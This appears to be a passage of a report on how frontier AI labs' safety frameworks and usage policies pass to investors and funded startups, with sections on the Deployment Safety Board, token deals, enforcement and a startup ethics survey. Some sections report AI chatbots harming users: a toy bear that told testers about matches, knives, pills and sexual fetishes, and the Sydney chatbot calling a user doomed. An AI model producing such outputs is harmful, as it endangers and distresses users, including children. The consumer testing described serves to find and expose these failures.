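| Areas | CBRN weapons, automated AI research; cyberattacks under study | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy |
| Thresholds | Two in each main area | One in each area | Four risk levels | Four risk levels |
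| Outside testing or review | Intention to explore outside oversight | Specialist firms and academics | Plans for outside audits | Outside experts "as appropriate" |
| If a model crosses a threshold | Stronger safeguards, with conditions for halting release and development | No release until safeguards are adequate | No release above "medium" risk; no further development above "high" | No release above "medium" risk; a pause in development if safeguards fail |

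Anthropic published its safety policy seventeen months before Amazon, its investor, published one, so if either company borrowed from the other's written policy, it was Amazon. There is little evidence that it did. Both companies worry about a model that could help a non-expert make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but so do OpenAI and Microsoft.

The two frameworks differ in other areas. Amazon set a firm threshold for cyberattacks, while Anthropic had only promised to investigate the risk. Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Amazon's is a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous new models. Anthropic's threshold would therefore probably take effect earlier. METR found no conditions for halting development in Amazon's framework, although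 Anthropic's had them.

Amazon thanks METR for its feedback but does not name Anthropic in the framework's main text. The framework's central term, "Critical Capability Thresholds", seems to combine Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds" with Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", although Amazon does not own a stake in Google. Amazon seems to have drawn on what several labs had already published, which any company could have done.

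**Microsoft and OpenAI.** These two companies' rules are much more alike. OpenAI (2023) graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical, once before adding safeguards and again afterward. It would release only models that scored "medium" or lower the second time. Fourteen months later, Microsoft adopted the same four levels, two rounds of grading and limit on release.

Some of the wording is nearly identical too. In OpenAI's framework, one sign of critical risk is that a model enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector". Microsoft's equivalent is a meaningful boost to an expert's ability to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat". At medium risk, both companies describe a model that helps existing experts create a known CBRN threat.

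Microsoft probably based its safety rules on OpenAI's framework, though it does not credit OpenAI. If so, the rules spread from the funded lab to its investor. The investment may have made this easier, because the two companies' staff worked together on safety reviews, but Microsoft could have used the framework without investing, since OpenAI's text was public.

Microsoft also added its own initial screening step, which uses general tests of skills such as mathematical reasoning and software engineering. Only models with frontier capabilities go on to the tests for dangerous abilities.

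OpenAI had itself learned from a competitor. In its framework, OpenAI recognizes other organizations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies", the name Anthropic had given its policy three months earlier. Neither company had invested in the other, so this norm spread without an investment.

Companies without funding links often chose different designs. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and worked backward to the abilities that would make them possible. It kept this approach in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. xAI set numerical limits, such as requiring that its models answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But owning a stake in a lab did not guarantee a similar framework. Nvidia, a shareholder in OpenAI, wrote one that METR groups with Cohere's because both emphasize risks in particular uses of AI rather than focusing only on catastrophe.

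### Staff and shared advisers

Staff have also moved between these labs. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team on controlling very capable AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 OpenAI hired its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic.

These moves may have spread habits and technical knowledge, but they happened at the wrong times to explain how the first frameworks spread. Amodei left OpenAI before either company had a framework, and the other two changed jobs after both companies had one. The moves were also between competitors, so they can't explain why an investor's framework would resemble that of the lab it funds.

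Shared advisers are a better explanation, because two companies that follow the same advice will write similar rules even if neither has read the other's. METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks, commented on Amazon's draft and published example frameworks that any company could adapt. Companies could also draw on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier labs. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on which dangers a framework should cover, including CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Amazon and Microsoft both cite the Forum's work.

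### New laws and later revisions

Two sets of legal rules have since made frameworks less voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Both became final later in 2025, so they can't explain the rush that February, although companies had already seen drafts of the European code.

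The EU code and US state laws explain some later revisions. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the company's three existing areas, which brought its list into line with the EU code's. Its change log attributes the update to the code, the California law and a similar New York law.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on April 15, OpenAI had kept only the "high" and "critical" thresholds, stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research. If Microsoft had still been following OpenAI, we would expect it to make similar changes. Instead it kept all four levels and added manipulation, which is closely related to persuasion. By 2026 the law seems to have shaped Microsoft's framework more than OpenAI did.

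The law made only some parts of Microsoft's framework stricter. In 2025 Microsoft promised to repeat its detailed tests for dangerous abilities at least every six months. It now repeats them only when something materially changes a released model's risks, and it attributes the new policy to "emerging industry standards". It also reviews the framework every twelve months instead of every six, to match its legal obligations. It is still studying the two new risks and has not yet set thresholds for them.

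Other changes did tighten the framework. Microsoft added a round of screening after a model's final training and promised to publish material revisions within 30 days. It also agreed to disclose, where applicable, how outside experts took part in its tests.

Google DeepMind also broadened its framework. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. By December 2025 it also covered harmful manipulation and misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and undermines their control. Both additions are close to risks in the European code, but Google's stake in Anthropic is unlikely to explain them, since Anthropic was not tracking either risk under its own policy at the time.

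### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI did more than publish similar documents. They set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for serious risks before release. In its 2023 submission to the British government, Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021, two years before Anthropic published the first framework and well before any law or public commitment called for such a review.

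Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, before a model's first release or before its use in a later product. Their teams then prepared a detailed record of how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, drawing on Microsoft's internal responsible AI standard and OpenAI's experience building and releasing models. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4, and Microsoft ran a further safety review of each finished product.

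This is the best example of an investor and a lab sharing a safety procedure. It grew out of a partnership that Microsoft's investment helped create, and it gave each company a way to learn the other's methods. But there is good reason to doubt that it could stop a release.

In November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him he was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was authentic. Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot widely a few months later, and users elsewhere reported similar behavior. Microsoft told reporters that Sydney was an old name for a chat feature based on earlier models that it began testing in India in late 2020.

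Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, gave a different account in a 2024 *New York Times* report. He had heard that Microsoft tested the new Bing in India without the board's approval, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. When the board found out, he said, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. In his view, OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board, rarely slowed anything down.

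Microsoft denied this at the time. Its spokesperson said the tests in India had used no OpenAI models, and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier submission, which listed GPT-4 among the models that the joint board's process had covered.

Later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's book, reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors. He also told them that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the release in India was one of the warning signs that led the directors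 to dismiss Altman in 2023.

If these accounts are right, Microsoft ignored the shared rule when it wanted to test a product, and OpenAI let it. OpenAI may have been reluctant to object because it depended on Microsoft, though none of these accounts establishes this. Most of the directors who treated the incident as serious lost their seats soon after they dismissed Altman.

It is unclear whether the joint board still reviews models. Microsoft's 2026 framework does not mention the board, and it applies to models that Microsoft builds or substantially retrains. An OpenAI model that Microsoft resells unchanged therefore appears to fall outside Microsoft's framework, and any safety testing before its release would depend on OpenAI's framework or on whatever remains of the joint process.

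## What safety rules come with model access and credits?

A lab can enforce its usage policy on startups because most of them use its models through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The lab usually runs the model on machines it controls, so it can inspect the traffic and cut the connection, which an investor who only owns shares cannot do.

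### From the supplier to the end user

A startup might sell employers software that uses OpenAI's models to rank job applicants. It agrees to OpenAI's standard business contract by clicking "I agree", accepting an order form or starting to use the service. The May 2025 version makes the startup responsible for all activity under its account, including what employers do with the software. The startup must follow OpenAI's policies and may not let its users break them.

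OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban everyone from using its models for weapons development, fraud, sexual material involving children, political campaigning and real-money gambling. They also bar "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and employment is one of those areas. A startup's hiring software can rank applicants, but a person has to review the result before the employer rejects anyone.

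Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires more: the reviewer must be qualified to judge the recommendation and free to change it, and applicants must be told that AI helped produce it. In its 2025 *Usage Policy update*, Anthropic said these requirements applied only to output that consumers see, not to dealings between businesses, so a startup that sold only to employers might have been exempt. The requirements have since expanded, and the current policy explicitly names hiring decisions.

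Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires human supervision of automated decisions in high-risk fields. The three suppliers' rules differ most on children's access. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bar developers from using Gemini models in any service "likely to be accessed by" people under 18, while OpenAI and Anthropic allow such services if they meet certain requirements.

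| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes decisions about a person | Human review | Review by a qualified person who can change the result | Human supervision |
| Telling people that AI is involved | Required for synthetic voices | Required for high-risk advice and decisions, and for all consumer chatbots | Ban on passing off AI output as human work in order to deceive |
| Products for children | Allowed, with bans on harmful content | Allowed, with extra guidelines | Not allowed through the Gemini API |

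The supplier has no contract with the employer in this example, so the startup has to write the duties into its own terms. OpenAI's *Service Terms* require a company that offers synthetic voices to disclose that the speech comes from AI and to require its own users to do the same. Larger companies pass on whole policies. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and business information, lists an older Anthropic policy among the "third-party restrictions" on its products, and the software company Databricks reproduces OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) in its documentation. The recruiter who uses the ranking software may never read such a page.

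If an employer breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the startup to suspend that employer's account, and can suspend it directly if the startup is slow to act. OpenAI can also limit or suspend the startup's own access, without notice in urgent cases. It can end the contract if the startup commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it within 30 days. If somebody sues OpenAI over the startup's app, the startup must cover the cost, and the contract's usual cap on damages doesn't apply. This may do little to deter a startup with only a few months of cash, because it couldn't pay.

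All of these rules govern what a startup does with the model. None of the three suppliers makes an ordinary software startup publish a safety policy or hire an independent evaluator.

### When a cloud company sells the model

Many startups get a lab's model through a cloud company instead of from the lab, often because they have cloud credits to spend. Anthropic's policy still applies to them, since it covers "customers accessing Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers". But a different company may check whether they follow it.

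Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes how Google itself checks for misuse on Google Cloud. Automated classifiers look for suspicious activity, and Google may then log a customer's prompts to see whether the customer broke its policies. In 2025 Amazon told customers of Bedrock, its service for renting models, that the models' developers could not see their prompts or the answers. Microsoft also ran its own abuse monitoring for the OpenAI models it sold, and let approved customers opt out of human review.

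Under arrangements like these, a lab writes the rules and depends on a cloud company to notice when somebody breaks them. This affects the large part of Anthropic's business that runs through cloud marketplaces. The cloud company often owns part of the lab, and it earns more when customers use more. Amazon and Microsoft also have reputations to protect, so this doesn't make them careless enforcers. Still, a lab could have a strict policy and little idea how well it works for customers it never deals with.

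Smaller intermediaries create a similar blind spot because a company that resells access to many models may appear to the lab as one large customer, even when hundreds of startups unknown to the lab use it. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required such companies to get its review and approval before reselling access to its models. The rule doesn't cover an ordinary app that uses a model to power its features. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), permissions in existing agreements remain valid, so the new rule may change little for resellers that already have a contract.

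### Two million dollars in tokens

Cloud companies have given credits to startups for years, usually without asking for shares. In 2025 Google advertised up to $350,000 in cloud credits for AI startups, and Microsoft up to $150,000. These programs are a form of marketing that wins customers while they are small. The credits buy service under the ordinary terms.

OpenAI's offer in May 2026 was much larger, and it did ask for shares. Altman announced that OpenAI would invest $2 million worth of tokens in every startup in the current batch at Y Combinator, the best-known startup accelerator, which he once ran. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman makes mic drop offer to every Y Combinator startup* (2026) counted about 169 startups in the batch. If all of them accepted, OpenAI would give out tokens with a list price of $338 million, though they would cost OpenAI less because the list price normally includes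 a profit.

In return, each startup signs an uncapped SAFE. A SAFE, short for "simple agreement for future equity", is a contract that turns into shares when the startup next sells shares at a set price. Many SAFEs have a cap, a maximum valuation for the conversion, which gives the early investor a better price if the company does very well. Without a cap, OpenAI gets its shares at the price the new investors pay. Its stake is therefore $2 million divided by the value of the company after the round:

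- at a valuation of $40 million, 2 ÷ 40 = 5%
- at a valuation of $100 million, 2 ÷ 100 = 2%

Later rounds shrink the stake further. If the company worth $40 million then issues new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged company, OpenAI's stake falls from 5% to 4%. A startup that never holds a priced round may never give OpenAI any shares.

A standard SAFE gives its holder almost no power until it converts. The holder can't vote, has no board seat and has no right to notice of shareholders' meetings. It usually has no right to regular financial reports unless a separate letter grants one. After conversion, OpenAI would normally hold voting shares, but it couldn't force a founder to do anything with 5% of the votes. If OpenAI wanted to require a startup to test its product before launch, it would need to write that into another contract.

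Neither TechCrunch nor Konduparty (2026), who reported that OpenAI's offer extended to Y Combinator's summer batch, mentions a safety condition among the terms. The debate that followed was about money and control. Critics warned that founders would give up too much of their companies and depend on a single supplier, and the investor Jason Calacanis thought OpenAI might learn about startups' ideas and compete with them. Supporters replied that AI startups spend heavily on models anyway.

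### What the equity adds

A startup that takes tokens from OpenAI accepts the same usage policy as one that pays by credit card. The published terms attach no extra safety duties to the shares.

The offer could still change a startup's rules by changing its supplier. A company that makes a reading tutor for eight-year-olds can't build it on Gemini under Google's current terms. With $2 million of OpenAI tokens, it would have little reason to consider Gemini, and it could launch under OpenAI's looser rule on children's products. If the applicant-ranking startup switched from Claude to an OpenAI model, its supplier would no longer require it to tell applicants about the AI. In both cases, the deal would bring weaker rules than the startup might otherwise have had. It would bring stricter rules to a startup that would otherwise have run an open model with no supervision.

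Prepaid tokens also make a suspension more costly. A startup with $1.5 million of tokens left can't spend them with another supplier, so it has a stronger reason to follow the policy than a competitor that pays monthly and could switch quickly. This is probably the best argument that credits help spread a supplier's rules, but it only works if the startup thinks the supplier will notice a breach.

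Part-ownership might make a supplier less willing to act on a breach it notices. This is a weak worry for the Y Combinator stakes because they are small. A 5% stake in a $40 million company is worth $2 million, and all 169 stakes together would come to about 0.03% of OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. A public scandal over a harmful product would probably cost OpenAI more than that. The worry is more serious when the supplier has backed a large startup, because suspending its access could damage a valuable investment and drive away a major customer. No case of a supplier overlooking a breach for this reason has come to light, but such a decision would not normally leave public evidence.

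OpenAI's current policy also allows case-by-case exceptions to its rules for "specific partners", after a review of the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Ownership isn't among the listed factors. OpenAI has not published a list of these exceptions, so it isn't clear whether backed startups get more of them than other customers.

The Y Combinator offer is useful to researchers because OpenAI made it to the whole spring batch, which avoids much of the selection problem. Researchers could compare how many companies in that batch and in the winter batch, which graduated too early for the offer, publish a safety policy or test their products. The comparison should include startups that declined the tokens, because those that accepted may differ from those that didn't. It would still be imperfect, since laws and customers' demands also changed during 2026.

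### A teddy bear loses its model

A supplier can discipline a company without owning any of it. OpenAI has no known stake in FoloToy, a Singapore toy maker that sold a $99 talking teddy bear, Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In November 2025, a consumer group tested Kumma and three other AI toys for U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025). The bear explained where to find matches and how to light them, and discussed sexual fetishes in detail once the testers raised the subject.

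OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and announced a safety audit, which took about a week. The bear no longer gave the instructions about matches or talked about fetishes when PIRG tested it again in December. The suspension probably contributed to these changes, although bad publicity just before Christmas would also have pushed the company to make them.

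It is unclear what happened to FoloToy's access afterward. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* found that FoloToy's website soon offered customers a choice of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models. Neither company confirmed that OpenAI had lifted the suspension, so the headline went further than the evidence. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that, according to FoloToy's site, the bear now ran on Coze, a platform owned by China's ByteDance. In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1.

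So either FoloToy was advertising a model it didn't have, or it had found another way to get access. *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* suggests that it could have opened a new account under a different name. It might also have gone through a reseller, which OpenAI's new approval rule should make harder. OpenAI did not explain, and the uncertainty is a problem. Other customers have less reason to take a ban seriously if a company that OpenAI has publicly banned can go on advertising its models for four months.

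### How closely suppliers check

Until October 2022, OpenAI required developers to submit each app for review and wait for approval before launch, according to the change log of its usage policies. Two weeks after ending that requirement, it also stopped requiring developers to register their apps and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead. Reviewing every app by hand would be very expensive today, but under the old system somebody at OpenAI knew what a startup was building before the public could use it.

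To test what had replaced that review, PIRG researchers signed up as developers with five suppliers for a March 2026 report. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions about the product and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated a talking teddy bear on the platforms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in under 15 minutes each. The test shows that little prevented them from building it. It doesn't prove that all three companies would have let a finished toy go on sale, and OpenAI and Anthropic do permit products for children.

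Anthropic's questions also had a gap. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reported that developers who registered as individuals rather than organizations were never shown Anthropic's extra guidelines on products for minors. A founder who signs up before forming a company could easily miss them.

More than 20 toys on sale claimed to use OpenAI's models, and five claimed to use Google's despite its outright ban. Some of these claims are doubtful, since a few of the toys' makers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products. Suppliers can't always tell whether a toy uses their models either. When Harding asked about an AI rabbit that the toymaker Alilo advertised as running on GPT-4o mini, OpenAI replied that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API traffic from Alilo's domain, and would investigate.

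It is hard to say how typical toys are. They are cheap to make, many of their makers are small and far from the supplier, and a consumer group can buy one and talk to it. Only an employer could test the applicant-ranking software that way. OpenAI says it also runs classifiers to detect harm to minors, which may catch many offenders that never make the news.

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. He found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, and argued that enforcement is difficult in practice. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, but the total includes both spammers and businesses, so it doesn't show how often Anthropic suspends startups, let alone startups in which it holds shares.

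The contracts make it harder for outsiders to learn how safety rules are enforced. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bars either side from making public statements about the relationship without the other's written permission, so a startup that received a warning could not freely announce it. OpenAI's current policy also bans "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, that might cover tests like the ones by PIRG that led to OpenAI's most visible enforcement case. OpenAI suspended the toy maker in response to PIRG's report, so it evidently found the testing useful.

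### Losing access for commercial reasons

Suppliers also cut off customers for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2025 the coding startup Windsurf said Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch event that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for long-term customers.

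Nobody accused Windsurf of breaking the usage policy. It bought some capacity from other providers of Claude, but not enough, and steered its users toward Google's Gemini. The sale to OpenAI then fell through. In July, another coding company, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf, and Windsurf regained access to Claude.

Anthropic was within its rights, and few companies would happily supply a competitor. But a founder who watched this happen learned that obeying the policy doesn't protect a startup's access. The sensible response is to build a product that can switch models within days, which also gives the startup much less to fear from a safety suspension. A supplier that wanted startups to take its safety rules seriously would therefore have a reason to limit cutoffs over commercial disputes, perhaps by promising several months' notice except in cases of harm.

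The usage policies serve both safety and commercial purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using a model's output to train other models. OpenAI's stated reason is that such training can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. That is a fair concern, but the ban applies specifically to models meant as alternatives to OpenAI's own, and it would protect OpenAI's business just as well if there were no safety issue.

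### Leaving the policy behind

Startups can often switch models easily. In 2025 Cursor, which the OpenAI Startup Fund had backed, offered models from Anthropic and Google alongside OpenAI's, so a lab's investment does not necessarily tie a startup to that lab's models. FoloToy already let customers choose among several models before its suspension. Its bear, Kumma, had given PIRG's testers advice on finding knives and pills while running on a Mistral model, so losing OpenAI's model would not by itself have made the bear safe.

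A startup that switches suppliers comes under the new supplier's policy. If it switches instead to an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, it can run the model on its own machines, where no supplier reads the prompts or can shut the product down. Some open-weight models still come with rules, such as the usage policy Meta attached to the license for its Llama models. But to enforce that policy, Meta would have to discover a breach without seeing any of the traffic, and then probably go to court.

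Token deals make this kind of exit less attractive while the tokens last. A startup with $2 million in OpenAI tokens won't pay for its own machines to save money. When the tokens run out, it has to pay full price for the first time, and by then it may have enough users to make switching to a cheaper open model worthwhile. If it switches, the supplier's rules would stop applying at a time when the product is reaching more people.

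A retailer's safety rules don't depend on which AI model a product uses. Ulanoff (2026) reported in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that Amazon began removing many AI toys in December 2026 and introduced safety checks for new ones. Amazon was acting as a retailer, not as an investor, and a retailer can refuse a toy that runs on an open-weight model as easily as one that runs on Claude.

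## Are startups with ties to large technology firms more likely to adopt ethics principles?

The best statistical evidence on which startups adopt ethics principles comes from a survey of AI companies in early 2021. In *Ethical AI development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) found that startups that got data by collaborating with a technology firm were considerably more likely to have ethics principles. They did not ask whether the partner owned any of the startup, so their result is about business relationships in general rather than investment.

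Between January and March 2021, the researchers contacted 3,790 startups around the world and received 225 replies (6%). They addressed the survey to founders and other executives who knew the company's technology. Their main analysis covers 160 companies, which were about four years old and had 36 employees on average. Of these, 93 (58%) said they had ethical AI principles and 45% a data-sharing tie.

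The ties in the survey did not have to be with large firms. The paper describes the partners as "high-technology firms" and gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google as examples, but the survey question was "Do you collaborate with other technology firms to access data?" A startup that got map data from a company of 50 people could truthfully answer yes. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports that in a larger sample of 376 startups, 48% had a data-sharing tie, but only 15% had one with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If the 2021 sample was similar, about two thirds of its ties were with other companies.

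The principles dealt mostly with bias, fairness and privacy. For example, they might forbid a startup from training a model on people's ethnicity or selling to an authoritarian police force. No AI company had yet published a frontier safety framework, and the researchers did not ask about tests for dangerous capabilities. The survey therefore measures how an older norm spread, through a relationship that need not involve an ownership stake. It is still useful because it compares startups with and without such ties, which a study of individual deals can't do.

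### A gap of 23 percentage points

Bessen and colleagues estimated the link with a regression, a method for comparing companies while holding some of their other differences constant. In simplified form, their equation is:

principles = b₀ + b₁ × tie + b₂ × small + b₃ × venture city + b₄ × λ + error

"Principles" equals 1 for a startup that has them and 0 for one that doesn't, and "tie" works the same way. "Small" marks startups with fewer than 11 employees. "Venture city" marks startups headquartered in a center of venture capital, such as San Francisco or London. The last term, λ, corrects for startups that didn't reply. Because the outcome is either 0 or 1, b₁ is the difference a tie makes to the share of startups with principles.

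The estimate of b₁ is 0.23, or 23 percentage points. We can turn this into adoption rates. If x is the share of startups without a tie that have principles, then x + 0.23 is the share among startups with a tie, and the two groups together must average 58%:

0.55x + 0.45(x + 0.23) = 0.58, so x ≈ 0.48

About 48% of startups without ties to large technology firms had ethics principles (roughly 42 of 88), compared with 71% of those with ties (roughly 51 of 72). The sample is small, so the estimated difference of 23 percentage points is imprecise, with a standard error of 8.1 points and a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 39 points.

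A 6% response rate could bias this result if the startups that replied were unusual. The researchers used a method by the economist James Heckman to correct for this. They first predicted how likely each startup was to reply from its age and location. Californian startups, for instance, were much less likely to answer than others. They then converted each prediction into a number called the inverse Mills ratio:

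λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here z is the startup's predicted score, φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that score, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to its left. The ratio is high for a startup that seemed unlikely to reply. Adding it to the regression adjusts the estimate if startups that rarely reply also differ in their principles. But age and location are a weak basis for this correction, because they can't distinguish founders who replied because they were proud of their company's ethics from founders who replied because they had time.

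The researchers also used matching, which sorts companies into broad groups and weights them so that both sides of a comparison have the same mix. Before matching, 75% of startups without principles were less than three years old, compared with 56% of startups with them. The weights made these shares equal. But the researchers matched startups that had principles with startups that didn't, which did not make startups with and without ties any more alike. To isolate the effect of a tie, they would have needed to match startups that had a tie with similar startups that had none.

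None of these adjustments changes the result much. The gap is 0.229 both with no controls and with every correction, and it never falls below 0.216. This is reassuring because the finding doesn't depend on one statistical choice, but it also means the 23 points are essentially the raw difference between the two groups.

### What startups gave up for their principles

More than half of the surveyed startups with ethics principles said they had lost something by following them. The table shows how these actions differed between startups with and without ties to large technology firms. The last two columns use the same calculation as above.

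| | All startups | Effect of a tie (points) | Without a tie | With a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had ethics principles | 58% | +23 | 48% | 71% |
| Turned down business because of them | 23% | +23 | 13% | 36% |
| Stopped using some training data because of them | 21% | +15 | 14% | 29% |
| Dismissed an employee because of them | 7% | +10 | 3% | 12% |
| Considered diversity when choosing training data | 46% | +19 | 37% | 57% |
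| Offered training on unconscious bias | 27% | +5 (not significant) | 25% | 30% |

Turning down a customer is the strongest evidence in the survey because it costs the startup money. But part of the gap between startups with and without ties is automatic. The survey asked only startups with principles about the three costly acts, yet the regression covers all 160 companies, so startups without principles are apparently counted as never having turned down business for ethical reasons. Startups with ties more often had principles, so more of them could answer yes.

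Of the 93 startups with principles, 37 (40%) had turned down business. If a tie made startups more likely to adopt principles but no more likely to act on them, the gap in refusals would be 40% of the 23-point gap in adoption, or about 9 points. The actual gap in refusals is 23 points, so most of it needs another explanation. About half of the startups with both principles and a tie had turned down business, compared with about a quarter of those with principles and no tie.

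This large difference makes it harder to see the principles as just for show, but it could still reflect the startups' circumstances more than their character. Startups with well-known partners probably hear from more customers, so they have more chances to refuse one, and startups that get data from partners have more data to drop. Only 10 companies reported a dismissal, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. The answers are also founders' own accounts of their reasons, and Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the losses might have happened anyway.

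### Money behaved differently

Although startups that share data with a technology firm are more likely to have principles, startups in the survey with funding from institutional investors were 25 percentage points less likely to have them than other startups. Institutional investors here are professional funds that invest at the Series A stage, usually the first large round after a startup's initial seed money, or later. Whether a startup had raised any money by the end of 2019 made no clear difference.

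The paper's abstract gives the opposite impression. It lists startups with earlier, non-seed funding from institutional investors among those "more likely to establish ethical AI principles". The claim depends on an interaction term, which measures whether two characteristics together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The interaction between early funding and institutional funding is +0.37, but it has to be added to the two separate effects, both of which are negative:

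| Startup's funding | Difference from startups with neither kind (points) |
|---|---|
| Raised money by the end of 2019, but not from institutional investors | −47 |
| Institutional investors only | −6 |
| Both | −47 − 6 + 37 = −16 |

With unrounded figures, the last total is −16 or −17, depending on which corrections the regression includes. So startups with both kinds of funding were less likely to have principles than startups with neither. The positive interaction shows only that, among startups that had raised money early, those with institutional investors were more likely to have principles than those without. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, the version published at a conference in July 2022, keeps the finding about data-sharing ties but no longer mentions institutional funding in its abstract.

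The negative figure is also somewhat doubtful. Bessen and colleagues write that 24% of startups had institutional funding at Series A or later, but their summary table gives 11% for that group and 24% for startups with seed funding, so it is unclear which startups the regression counted as having institutional funding. The results table also shows institutional funding explaining none of the variation in adoption, which can't be right if it lowers adoption by 25 points. The survey is therefore not good evidence that funding either encourages or discourages startups from adopting principles.

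The study also did not separate corporate investors from financial ones. It would have counted money from Google the same as money from an ordinary venture fund, so a lab's investment could have an effect that the average hides.

Interviews from the same period suggest why ordinary investors might not encourage careful practice. Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 people at 20 early-stage American startups for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*. Many valued scientific rigor, but found that investors and clients either lacked the technical knowledge to appreciate it or cared more about business goals. Some founders therefore marketed their products with claims about AI that they privately considered hype, while trying to keep their technical work sound. This suggests that a founder seeking money had little to gain from talking about caution, but the interviews were mainly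 about how founders talk about and build AI, so they don't show that investors opposed ethics policies.

Investors can ask the startups they fund to adopt ethics principles. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that specializes in AI, includes a clause in its term sheets asking companies to adopt a policy on the ethical use of AI, according to RFK Human Rights. A term sheet sets out the main conditions of an investment before the parties sign the full contract. The FTC's study of the large cloud deals did not describe this kind of request. The clause requires only a written policy, but it shows that founders will take money from an investor who asks for one.

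### Why did startups with a tie adopt principles more often?

*Ethics and AI Startups*, a summary of the survey by Bessen, Impink and colleagues, reports that startups with a relationship with firms like Amazon, Google or Microsoft were more likely to have ethics principles, though it gives no figure. It suggests that large technology firms may be setting norms by advising customers and partners to follow their policies. The full paper adds that this advice might come through corporate accelerators, marketing programs or cloud services, which are very similar to the channels through which labs now support startups. But the survey had no question about advice, so this explanation remains a guess.

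It is just as plausible that technology firms choose careful partners. A company that hands over its data risks lawsuits and bad publicity if the startup misuses it. Impink's presentation similarly describes biased AI at a startup as a risk to the established firm that supplies the startup. Under this explanation, the principles came first and helped the startup win the partnership. Bessen and colleagues say they can't rule this out. They surveyed startups only once, in early 2021, and didn't record whether a startup wrote its principles before or after it found its partner.

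Some startups may also have had the resources or the need for both ethics principles and a tie to a large technology firm. About 75% of startups with more than 50 employees had principles, compared with 60% of smaller ones, and a larger company can presumably negotiate more partnerships as well. The regression controls for size only by separating startups with fewer than 11 employees from the rest, so it treats companies with 12 and 200 employees as the same size. An effect of size could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of the tie.

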